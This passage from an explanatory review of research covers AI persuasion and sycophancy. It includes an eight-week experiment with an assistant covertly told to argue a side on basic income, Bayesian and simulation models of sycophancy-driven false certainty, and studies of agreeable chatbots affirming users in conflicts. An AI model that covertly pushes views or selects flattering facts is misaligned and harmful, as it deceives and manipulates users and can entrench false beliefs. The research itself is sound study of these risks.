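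The survey measured support for basic income with three questions, before and after the final chat. The covert effect comes from the answers before it, which allowed the researchers to count the people awaiting an overt conversation as additional controls. All figures show movement towards the side that the assistant argued, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
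|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points, for or against $1,500 a month | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The overt conversation would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, and the covert persuasion to about the 51st. The covert effect is statistically significant in a one-sided test, but its interval starts almost at zero, so the true effect may be even smaller than the estimate. The experiment was large enough to make a covert effect of more than about 0.07 unlikely. Seven weekly surveys during the treatment detected no effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

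### Why the covert effect was so small

One explanation is that the assistant had few chances to persuade users. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen it do so. The researchers then put an economics story and some suggested economic topics on everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Many of the mentions did not clearly support the assigned side, and the assistant clearly argued that side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per user over eight weeks.

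Most other political subjects would have been discussed even less often. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. The midterm elections, which were at most about three months away, came up in 0.7%.

Rarity alone does not seem to explain the smaller effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its effect on each was about 0.07 standard deviations, still a fifth of the overt effect.

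Velez and colleagues also used earlier conversations to predict how often each user would give the assistant an opening to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too small a difference for the experiment to detect reliably. The result does rule out the possibility that each passing mention was as powerful as an overt conversation.

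Weak models are an unlikely explanation. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people before the launch, one openly persuasive conversation about basic income shifted views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

Hiding the instruction does not by itself explain the result either. During the first weeks on the platform, the researchers had compared a hidden instruction to stress the benefits of social media for mental health with an instruction to give a balanced account. In that earlier test, they paid people to discuss social media, and the slanted assistant shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations.

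Covert persuasion can therefore work when people discuss the subject directly. In the main experiment, sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Someone asking for help with a household budget may pay little attention to two sentences about government policy.

The effects also faded. The shift in views on social media fell from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine. The covert effect was 0.10 among people who had given the assistant an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, compared with 0.06 among those who had done so in the previous seven days. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive.

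Fading also makes the tenfold difference between the two treatments somewhat misleading. The survey measured the overt effect immediately, but some people had seen the covert arguments weeks earlier. If the overt effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, about four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The experiment therefore can't show how long the overt effect lasted.

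Other information may also have diluted the assistant's influence. Over eight weeks, people read news and talk to friends, and the assistant contributed only a few sentences. Random assignment prevents this from biasing the comparison, but the experiment did not measure whether it weakened the effect. Dilution would probably be greater for an election issue than for basic income, which gets little attention from politicians.

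Some users may also have become suspicious. The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often, so suspicion was probably a minor factor.

We can't tell from the experiment how much each of these explanations contributed. We suspect that the brevity and rarity of the mentions, along with fading, account for most of the difference.

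### How much weight users give an answer

These results give a rough estimate of how much weight users give an assistant's answers. Suppose an assistant arguing for a position is at the far end of the scale. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed began at least 50 points from full agreement, so their average shift of 15.2 points closed at most about 30% of the gap. In the American experiment, people began at least two points from the far end of a five-point scale, so the overt conversation closed at most about 25% of the gap and the eight weeks of covert persuasion at most 2.5%.

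A weight of 25% means that a person's prior counted for three times as much as the conversation. The film-goer's first session had a weight of 33%, because she had a prior strength of 20 and received ten examples. That is somewhat high for a conversation designed to persuade, and far too high for passing remarks. However, all these estimates concern political views. People may give an assistant more weight on questions such as the length of films, where they have less at stake and expect it to be right.

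The total effect of repeated conversations is smaller than the effect of one multiplied by their number, because each conversation starts with a smaller gap between the user's views and the assistant's, and part of the earlier shift fades before the next. Simple multiplication would imply that eight overt conversations shift views by almost three standard deviations, which is implausible.

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a published result, includes both effects. Each conversation closes a share $w$ of the remaining gap, and a share $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. In the long run, the user's shift just after a conversation, as a share of the original gap, is

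$$x = \frac{w}{1 - r(1-w)}.$$

The table uses a weight of 25% and assumes that 40% of a shift survives for a month, roughly as in the British experiments:

| Overt conversations on the same topic | Shift just after each one | Shift just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| One only | 25% | – |
| One a month | 36% | 14% |
| One a week | 62% | 49% |
| Any frequency, with no fading | 100% | 100% |

Repeated conversations move the user only a little further toward the assistant's position if they are monthly, and much further if they are weekly, but even then she never reaches it. She ends at a compromise, like the forgetful user in the earlier turn-taking model. The user who remembers everything seems less realistic for political opinions.

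The table may still overstate the effect of repetition, since people could tire of hearing the same case or start to avoid the subject. But the effect of repeated arguments might also fade more slowly than that of a single one. Finding out would require repeating an overt conversation on the same topic with the same people, which none of the experiments described here did.

### Default leanings, and learning something true

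Most of these assistants had instructions to persuade. An ordinary assistant may lean towards one side without anyone intending it, though usually less strongly. *IssueBench* (2025) measures such leanings with about 2.5 million prompts, which combine 212 political issues with templates taken from real requests for writing help. A widely used model that tended to write negatively about AI regulation, for example, could plausibly turn its users against regulation. This remains a conjecture, because *IssueBench* does not measure how readers respond. The closest evidence on readers is Glickman and Sharot's test with pictures of financial managers, in which an image generator slightly shifted people's choices without any instruction to do so.

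A default leaning could matter even if it moves each person less than deliberate persuasion does. The covert assistant pushed supporters of basic income against it and opponents toward it, which across a whole population would mostly reduce the spread of opinion. A default leaning pushes everyone in the same direction, so small shifts change the average. It also appears when users raise a subject themselves, so they may pay more attention to it than they did to the covert remarks.

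A shift towards an assistant may also reflect learning. People who give up a conspiracy theory after hearing good evidence against it have improved their beliefs, even if the researchers set out to persuade them. Facts were important in the British experiments, which is reassuring. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

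But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Chatbots in the election experiments also made inaccurate claims, and those that supported right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries studied.

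Accurate claims can also mislead if the assistant selects them to support one side, as it did with the film-goer's long films. In the American experiment, the overt conversation moved supporters of basic income against it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. Both groups talked to the same chatbot and moved towards whichever side it was instructed to argue.

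## Why agreement makes a user certain

The assistants in the persuasion experiments argued for a side, but an assistant with no side can also change what a user believes by building its answers on her latest guess. Batista and Griffiths analysed the extreme case, in which every example comes from the user's own hypothesis and she treats it as independent evidence. Each such user grows more certain, although the average belief across users stays where it started.

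### Why the average does not move

In this analysis, the user states a hypothesis $h^*$, which she picks at random according to her current probabilities. An honest assistant ignores the hypothesis and gives examples of what actually happens. Her beliefs then concentrate on the hypothesis that best predicts the facts, which is the true one if she has considered it. A sycophantic assistant draws its examples from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the distribution she would expect if $h^*$ were true.

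The film-goer starts out 60% confident that films are getting longer. Suppose two thirds of examples would be long films if that were true, and one third if it were not. She suggests "longer" 60% of the time, and the assistant then names a long film two thirds of the time. She suggests the opposite 40% of the time, and the assistant then names a long film one third of the time. She therefore hears about a long film 53% of the time, which raises her confidence to 75%, as in the opening example. The other 47% of the time she hears about a short film, and her confidence falls to 43%. The average of 75% and 43%, weighted by how often each happens, is her original 60%.

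This is no accident of the numbers. For any hypothesis $h$, the average posterior is

$$\sum_d \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')} \times \sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*) \;=\; \sum_d p(d \mid h)\,p(h) \;=\; p(h).$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule, and its denominator is the probability the user assigns to hearing example $d$. The factor after the fraction is the probability that the assistant actually gives that example. The two probabilities are equal because the assistant generates examples from her own beliefs, so they cancel, leaving the prior.

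The chain of learners returned to their shared prior under almost the same algebra. That chain kept switching between views because each learner started afresh, but the film-goer carries her posterior into the next turn, so she eventually stops switching.

Her belief stops changing only at 0% or 100%, because the next example moves it from any value in between. Since the average belief across users like her must stay at 60%, about 60% of them end up certain that films are getting longer, and the other 40% end up certain that they are not. With these numbers, a user who becomes certain that films are getting longer needs 21 examples on average to pass 99%. The user's prior sets the odds of each outcome. Neither the actual length of films nor the assistant's own prior affects any of this.

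The same share of users ends up on each side whether a user sticks to her first guess or picks again on every turn, because the probability of each possible sequence of examples is the same in both cases.

### An urn that learns from its own draws

A classic puzzle in probability has the same structure. An urn contains some red and white balls. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first few draws change the mixture a lot and later ones hardly change it, so the share of red balls settles, but at a different value each time the experiment is run. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

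The urn behaves like a learner who updates on her own predictions. Its starting balls represent her prior, and each draw represents an example generated from her current beliefs. An urn that starts with $a$ red and $b$ white balls corresponds to a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, and its final share of red is a random sample from that prior.

An urn with 12 red and 8 white balls can represent the film-goer who believed that 60% of new films run more than two hours, with a prior strength of 20. Her assistant has a mirroring weight of 1 and describes one film at a time. Her estimate usually ends within about 11 points of 60%, which hardly looks extreme, but her certainty does. After 2,000 films, her belief has a strength of 2,020, although she has learned nothing about films. With a weaker prior of 3 red and 2 white balls, her estimate would typically end about 20 points from 60%.

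The general result goes back to Joseph Doob in 1949. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, explain it as two equivalent ways of drawing a random value from someone's beliefs. You can draw it directly, or you can simulate an observation from her predictions, update on it as if it were real, and repeat until the estimate settles. In their example, ten real observations give an estimate of 1.84 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Each run then adds 1,000 simulated observations and settles at its own value, and the values from many runs together reproduce the original uncertainty.

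Statisticians can use this procedure deliberately, because the spread across runs shows how uncertain they are. A user talking to a sycophantic assistant sees only one run and mistakes its endpoint for a discovery.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with the 2-4-6 experiment described earlier, a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In each round, the 557 participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then supplied the next sequence. Every participant met one of five versions of the chatbot:

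| Chatbot | Sequences it gave | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Fitted the rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "increases by 2" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about sequences, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Fitted both the rule and the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
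| Default | No instructions beyond running the game | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. Batista and Griffiths treat these two increases as equivalent because the difference is small. Confidence fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

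The default chatbot therefore had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. This was probably because of which sequences people saw, rather than compliments. The agreeable chatbot praised people, yet slightly more of them found the rule than with the default version.

The disconfirming chatbot did not clearly lead more people to the rule than the confirming one did, so the evidence that agreement hides the truth depends largely on the random sequences. These may have worked better because they broke several assumptions at once, whereas a sequence like 2-8-14 refutes "increases by 2" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order".

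More people also dropped out with the random chatbot, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% with the confirming one. This could bias the comparison if the people who left differed from those who stayed, but it is unlikely to explain the result. Even if everyone missing from the random group had gained as much confidence as the default group did, the average would still have fallen by about 47 points.

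The experiment supports the part of the theory about individuals. It provides little evidence about the average across users, because everyone saw the same first sequence and most people probably started with similar guesses. The 5.4-point rise is modest, although it came from only two new sequences on a question nobody cared about. A chatbot running a guessing game may also treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. Batista and Griffiths list this as one possible reason for the default behaviour, alongside training that rewards agreement.

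### A hundred rounds with a sycophantic chatbot

The simulations by Chandra and colleagues repeat the four steps described earlier in each round. The *sycophancy rate* $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot chooses the report that will most strengthen the view the user has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it reports one of its facts at random. The rate resembles the mirroring weight, except that it measures the share of whole answers that are sycophantic.

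The user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which is false in the simulation. The bot has two facts in each round, and each fact points towards the truth with probability 60%. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1. They counted the conversations in which the user at any point became at least 99% sure of the false claim, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

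Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she passes 99% certainty once she has heard 12 more reports for one side than for the other. With an impartial bot, she becomes 99% certain of the false side through bad luck in fewer than 0.8% of conversations. This share was significantly higher when the bot was sycophantic in a tenth of its answers, and it rose to a half when the bot was always sycophantic, because its reports then carry no information about which side is true and chance decides which side she ends on.

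With an always sycophantic bot, such a user passes 99% confidence in one side or the other after about 17 rounds on average. Her first remark takes her to 60% on the side she happened to mention, and from there she ends on that side about 74% of the time. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, that share would be exactly 60%. It is higher here because this bot always picks the most flattering report, whereas theirs only samples examples that fit her guess.

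Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invents reports at random, without regard to what the user thinks. It also misled users, but significantly less often than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. If it invented all its reports, about 23% of users would become 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds, compared with 50% for the sycophantic bot. The sycophantic bot is worse because each step toward the false claim makes the next one more likely.

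At high rates of sycophancy, this feedback can make a false belief permanent. A user who is almost sure that vaccines are dangerous says so nearly every time. She then hears evidence for the truth only when the bot is impartial and the fact it reports supports the truth, which happens with probability $0.6(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the rate of sycophancy. If $\pi$ is above one sixth, this probability is less than half, and each round makes her more sure on average. If $\pi$ is below one sixth, she may still become more than 99% sure for a while, but the impartial answers tend to bring her back.

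It is hard to say where real assistants fall. Chandra and colleagues suggest a rate of 50–70%, based on SycEval, but models in that test gave up a correct answer in 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures quite what $\pi$ stands for, so the simulations are better evidence of how the process works than of how often it happens.

### A chatbot that only tells the truth

Simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that preventing a chatbot from inventing things would only partly solve the problem. A bot that could report only true facts, but chose the most agreeable one, led fewer users into false certainty than a bot that invented reports. However, the share of users it misled still rose with the sycophancy rate, and was already significantly above the level for an impartial bot at a rate of 0.1.

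The explanation is that the bot can choose from many facts. Each fact has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way. With two facts, the chance that at least one points the wrong way is $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%. With five it is 92%, and with ten it is over 99%. So on a subject with a lot of mixed evidence, a truthful bot would nearly always have a fact that supports a mistaken user. The user goes wrong because she treats each fact as a random pick from everything the bot knows.

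When the bot has two facts per round, it must be sycophantic in more than about 42% of its answers before a false belief becomes self-sustaining, compared with 17% for the bot that can invent reports. Requiring the bot to be truthful therefore helps considerably in this simulation, but it would help less if the bot had more facts. The 2-4-6 experiment is a real example of selective truth, because the confirming chatbot's sequences all obeyed the rule and most people still missed it.

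### A user who has been warned

The second remedy is to tell users that chatbots may be sycophantic. In the simulations, the forewarned user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports, but not how often the bot is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and each round she updates her beliefs about both the vaccines and the bot.

On average, she learns the bot's rate of sycophancy quite well. She discounts the answers and stays near 50% when the rate is high, but trusts them and moves towards the truth when it is low. False certainty became much rarer at every rate, but with the bot that can invent reports it was still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when the rate was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards it declined, because constant agreement is easy to notice. Moderate sycophancy is the most dangerous for this user because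 the bot is honest often enough to keep her trust.

With the two remedies combined, false certainty remained significantly above the impartial level at all rates from 0.2 upwards, and the truthful bot misled forewarned users more than the inventing one did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. An always sycophantic bot that invents reports agrees with the user every time, but one limited to the truth sometimes has no agreeable fact to offer, so its answers look more like honest ones.

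These increases are small in absolute terms. PPC Land, a trade news site, notes that the chart of results for forewarned users only goes up to 1.5%, while the one for naive users goes up to 60%. Probability theory limits how often forewarned users can be misled. If a user starts at 50% and understands correctly how the bot works, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false cannot exceed 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. Otherwise, she would be wrong more than 1% of the time when she was 99% sure.

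Chandra and colleagues conclude that warnings would reduce the problem without eliminating it, and they quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. In their simulations, however, the warning removes nearly all of the danger. The main reason for doubt is that a real warning might not produce a user like the simulated one, who knows the bot's exact method and never miscalculates. Chandra and colleagues intend her as an upper limit on how well people could resist.

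### A model with a tipping point

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the same loop with a differential equation. Their $H$ is the logarithm of the user's odds, so it is zero when she is undecided. If she has no initial leaning, it changes according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r\sinh H.$$

The first term pushes her away from indecision with strength $a$, which is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes her and how much she likes being flattered. The last term pulls her back towards indecision at a rate set by $r$.

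If $a$ is below $2r$, she always returns to indecision. Above $2r$, indecision becomes unstable, and she settles into one of two opposite beliefs. When $a$ is twice this threshold, she settles at about 90% or 10%. Because $a$ is a product, the loop disappears if the assistant never echoes her or if the echo has no effect on her.

Strong, reliable outside evidence can push a user from one of these states to the other. This is harder when the assistant selects its sources to suit her, because the evidence then shifts with her belief. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit the equation to data, so nobody knows which side of the threshold actual users are on. Unlike the two Bayesian analyses, their model allows for conviction to fade when nothing renews it.

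### Evidence from elsewhere

The users described by Batista and Griffiths and by Chandra and colleagues cannot look anything up. How much this matters depends on how good their other sources would be. Suppose an always sycophantic bot has made a user nearly certain of a false claim, and she sometimes consults a source that is right 90% of the time. On average, one such check outweighs four flattering answers. If her other sources were no better than the bot's facts, she would need more than five of them to outweigh each answer from the bot.

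Users may not check the answers that most need checking. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised to users who do not know how reliable it is in their field. The company gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check answers at a constant rate, the company does best when the assistant exaggerates, pushing its answers away from what users believe. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some answers.

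For the loop, this pattern of checking is unfortunate. The answers that build false certainty are the agreeable ones, and users let those through.

### Users who allow for flattery

The naive users in these models also never change how much they trust the assistant. An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that many people do better. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investments, donations and forecasts. They first said which way they leaned, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

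A short model in the same paper shows how this can happen. Two users begin a distance $g$ apart. The assistant has some real information, which it slants by an amount $\beta$ towards each user's side, and each user expects a slant of $\hat\beta$. If they give its answer a weight of $w$, the distance between them changes by

$$w\,\bigl[\,2(\beta - \hat\beta) - g\,\bigr].$$

If users expect the right amount of slant, the first term vanishes and they move closer together. Even users who expect no slant move closer together, as long as $\beta$ is less than half of $g$. The assistant in Batista and Griffiths's analysis had no information of its own that could bring users closer together, and that lack of information probably matters as much as the users' trust.

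Two other results from the experiment fit this account. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than people were used to, the gap was about as wide as it was without a chatbot. And people who used AI at least once a week converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned what to expect.

But participants also became more confident in their decisions, whichever kind of decision they made. On questions with a right answer, their accuracy improved too, so some of that confidence was justified. Each decision involved only one short conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether people would keep correcting for flattery over a hundred rounds.

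### Questions with more than two answers

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model is easier to mislead because she considers only two possibilities. An assistant that is honest half of the time can leave her certain of a falsehood. In the earlier model, the film-goer who remembers every session eventually reached the assistant's prior at any mirroring weight below 1. The results differ partly because the film-goer was estimating a percentage and could settle on any value that fitted what she heard.

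The user with two hypotheses can conclude only that 60% of reports should favour vaccines or that 40% should. If sycophancy produces a record in which 45% do, neither hypothesis fits exactly, but 40% fits better, and with enough reports she becomes certain of it. Someone who considered every percentage would conclude that the figure was 45%, which is still wrong but closer to the truth.

The proof that the average does not change holds for any number of hypotheses, but the meaning of certainty depends on the kind of question. A user who becomes certain about a yes-or-no question has reached an extreme, whereas on a question of degree she can become certain of a moderate position, as the urn example shows. A survey that recorded only her position would then show very little of her growing certainty.

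### Users who forget

In both Bayesian analyses, an example keeps its full weight permanently, but actual influence seems to fade. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from 19 people's chats. They estimated that the influence of a chatbot's message on the user halves in less than one turn, although the effects of successive messages can build up.

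Whether forgetting protects a user depends on what replaces the forgotten examples. If she returns to her original prior, as the forgetful user did in the turn-taking model, she cannot become certain. But new examples from the conversation may instead replace her old knowledge. In the urn, this corresponds to removing a random ball each time a new one goes in, which keeps the total at 20. The share of red balls then drifts, rather than settling near 60%, until all the balls are the same colour, which takes a few hundred draws on average. The chance that they are all red is 60%, the share the urn started with.

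## Effects of agreeable chatbots on confidence and belief

The Bayesian accounts by Batista and Griffiths and by Chandra and colleagues predict that an assistant that agrees with users makes them more confident in what they already suspect. The rule-discovery experiment supported this for individuals, but it tested beliefs about the 2-4-6 number rule, which few people care about. Other researchers have tested agreeable chatbots on political opinions, quarrels and everyday decisions.

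### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, a second with a chatbot instructed to question it, and a third with a chatbot given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation.

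A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. Chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes, according to the summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, compared chatbots that gave facts about the topic with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the rule-discovery experiment, in which the sequences people saw seemed to matter more than compliments. An assistant with a neutral tone could therefore still entrench a view if it picked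 its facts to suit the user.

People also preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to talk to them. They considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which would make it harder for people to discount one-sided facts from an agreeable chatbot. Talking to an agreeable chatbot also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy more highly relative to the average person's.

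### Quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people's belief that they are in the right in a conflict. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

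They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or sided with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. The table gives the difference between the affirming and disapproving replies, on scales from 1 to 7:

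| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its label made a significant difference to either measure, although people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. This may be partly because affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

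These differences are large for a single conversation, but they do not show how much of the change came from agreement, because the experiments had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as affirming, and they did not include a group that received no reply.

The average ratings of how much people felt in the right can be roughly reconstructed from the reported percentage changes. After an affirming reply, the averages were about 5.1 to 5.3 in all three experiments. After a disapproving reply, they were about 3.3 and 3.6 in the imagined dilemmas and 4.2 in the real conflicts. The effect was smallest for real conflicts because people remained surer of themselves after disapproval than they did in the imagined dilemmas. If people already rated themselves at about 5 before the chat, affirmation would have changed nothing and disapproval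 would account for the whole difference.

### Decisions where the gap narrowed

The decision experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, described earlier, did include a group without a chatbot. Talking to the default chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, which ranged from dividing money with a stranger to pricing a carbon offset. Only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a widening that was close to statistically significant.

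This looks like the opposite of what Rathje and colleagues found, but part of the disagreement disappears when we compare similar chatbots:

| Experiment | Chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Default | Chat about pets | No effect on attitudes |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | More extreme and certain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming | Disapproving chatbot | Surer of being in the right |
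| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Default | No chatbot | Opposite leanings moved closer |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Told to support the user's leaning | No chatbot | No significant change in the gap |

In both experiments with a default chatbot, making the chatbot more agreeable pushed people towards their original side, by 0.18 standard deviations in the decision tasks. The default chatbot had no effect on political attitudes but moved people's decisions closer together.

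The information in the advice probably explains much of this difference. Of the considerations the default chatbot raised, 62% supported the person's leaning. When the researchers told it to be more supportive, the share rose to 77% and most of the convergence disappeared. Opposite leanings also moved closer when the chatbot stated more objective facts. On questions with a right answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. In both experiments, facts seem to have influenced people, and the effect depended on whether the facts supported one side or both.

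But the existence of right answers cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap narrowed by similar amounts in objective and subjective tasks, and in moral and non-moral ones. Familiarity may also matter. Few people have thought much about how to price a carbon offset, so a new consideration could easily change their minds. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about abortion many times, so their prior strength is higher and the chatbot has less to add. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* acknowledges that agreement may do more to confirm people's views on subjects tied to their identity.

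The studies also measured different outcomes. Rathje and colleagues measured how certain people were of a political attitude. In the decision tasks, the chatbot made people more confident that they had chosen well, but it did not significantly change the gap between the two groups' confidence that their original side was right. A person can change their mind and be more confident in the new decision than they were in the old one. This confidence matters as much to an assistant's influence on users as the shift in their views, because a more confident user may be less likely to look for other advice.

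The choice of comparison also helps explain why studies disagree about what users like. Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with disapproving ones, and found that people rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to their source. The decision experiment compared a default chatbot that already agreed a lot with a more sycophantic one, which people found slightly less useful. People may like agreement only up to a point.

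### If agreement counts and disagreement does not

Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered disagreeable chatbots highly biased. A user with that attitude might accept an assistant's agreement as evidence but dismiss its disagreement, so only agreement would affect her confidence.

Someone who followed Bayes' rule could not respond in this way. If she expects an assistant to agree with probability $q$, and agreement would raise her confidence by $a$, then disagreement must lower it by an amount $b$ such that

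$$q\,a = (1-q)\,b.$$

Before hearing an assistant's answer, a user should expect her confidence to stay the same on average. If she expected it to rise, she should already be more confident. Suppose she expects the assistant to agree 80% of the time, and agreement raises her confidence by 3 percentage points. Disagreement should then lower it by 12. When an assistant usually agrees, its disagreement is more informative and should change her confidence more than its agreement does.

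If disagreement really had no effect, confidence could only rise. Suppose the film-goer is 60% sure that films are getting longer, and each agreeing answer multiplies her odds by 1.2. The table shows her confidence after 20 answers. The numbers are invented.

| Share of answers that agree | Disagreement divides her odds by 1.2 | Disagreement has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 97% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
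| 20% | 14% | 76% |

The asymmetry makes little difference if the assistant nearly always agrees, because the user becomes certain either way. It matters most with a balanced assistant, which would leave a symmetric user's confidence unchanged but make an asymmetric user 90% sure. Even an assistant that usually disagreed would make the asymmetric user more confident, so reducing sycophancy would slow the growth of her confidence without stopping it.

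There are good reasons to doubt that this happens. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, disagreeable chatbots reduced people's certainty, even though people thought the chatbots were biased. The effect of agreement may also shrink with repetition or fade between conversations, as the effects of persuasion do.

None of these experiments can settle the question, because each measured the effect of a single conversation or reply on a given topic. Participants in the decision experiment talked to chatbots six or seven times, and the chatbot's effect on the gap showed no trend over the session, but each conversation was about a new decision, so one round of agreement could not build on another. A better test would randomly assign people to more or less agreeable assistants for several weeks, much as the eight-week field experiment did with covert persuasion, and measure their confidence on the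 same questions throughout.

### Counting people who came to harm

Some people have had long conversations with chatbots that ended in delusions, but nobody knows how many. Much of the evidence comes from the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that collects these accounts and has a support group. Michigan Public (2026) reported around 200 members in January 2026, while The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports about 400, with about 20 people at each meeting. The group began vetting applicants after defenders of AI disrupted early meetings.

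ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users, so 400 people would be one in 2.5 million of them. This ratio doesn't show how often delusions occur, because people are counted only if they realise that something went wrong, link it to a chatbot, hear about the group and want to join. People who are still deluded are especially unlikely to do so. The count may also include people whose problems were not caused by a chatbot.

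Medical records avoid some of these difficulties. Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Here, too, a case appears only if the patient mentions the chatbot and the psychiatrist writes it down, and the review looked for any harm to mental health, not only delusion.

### The chat logs of 19 users

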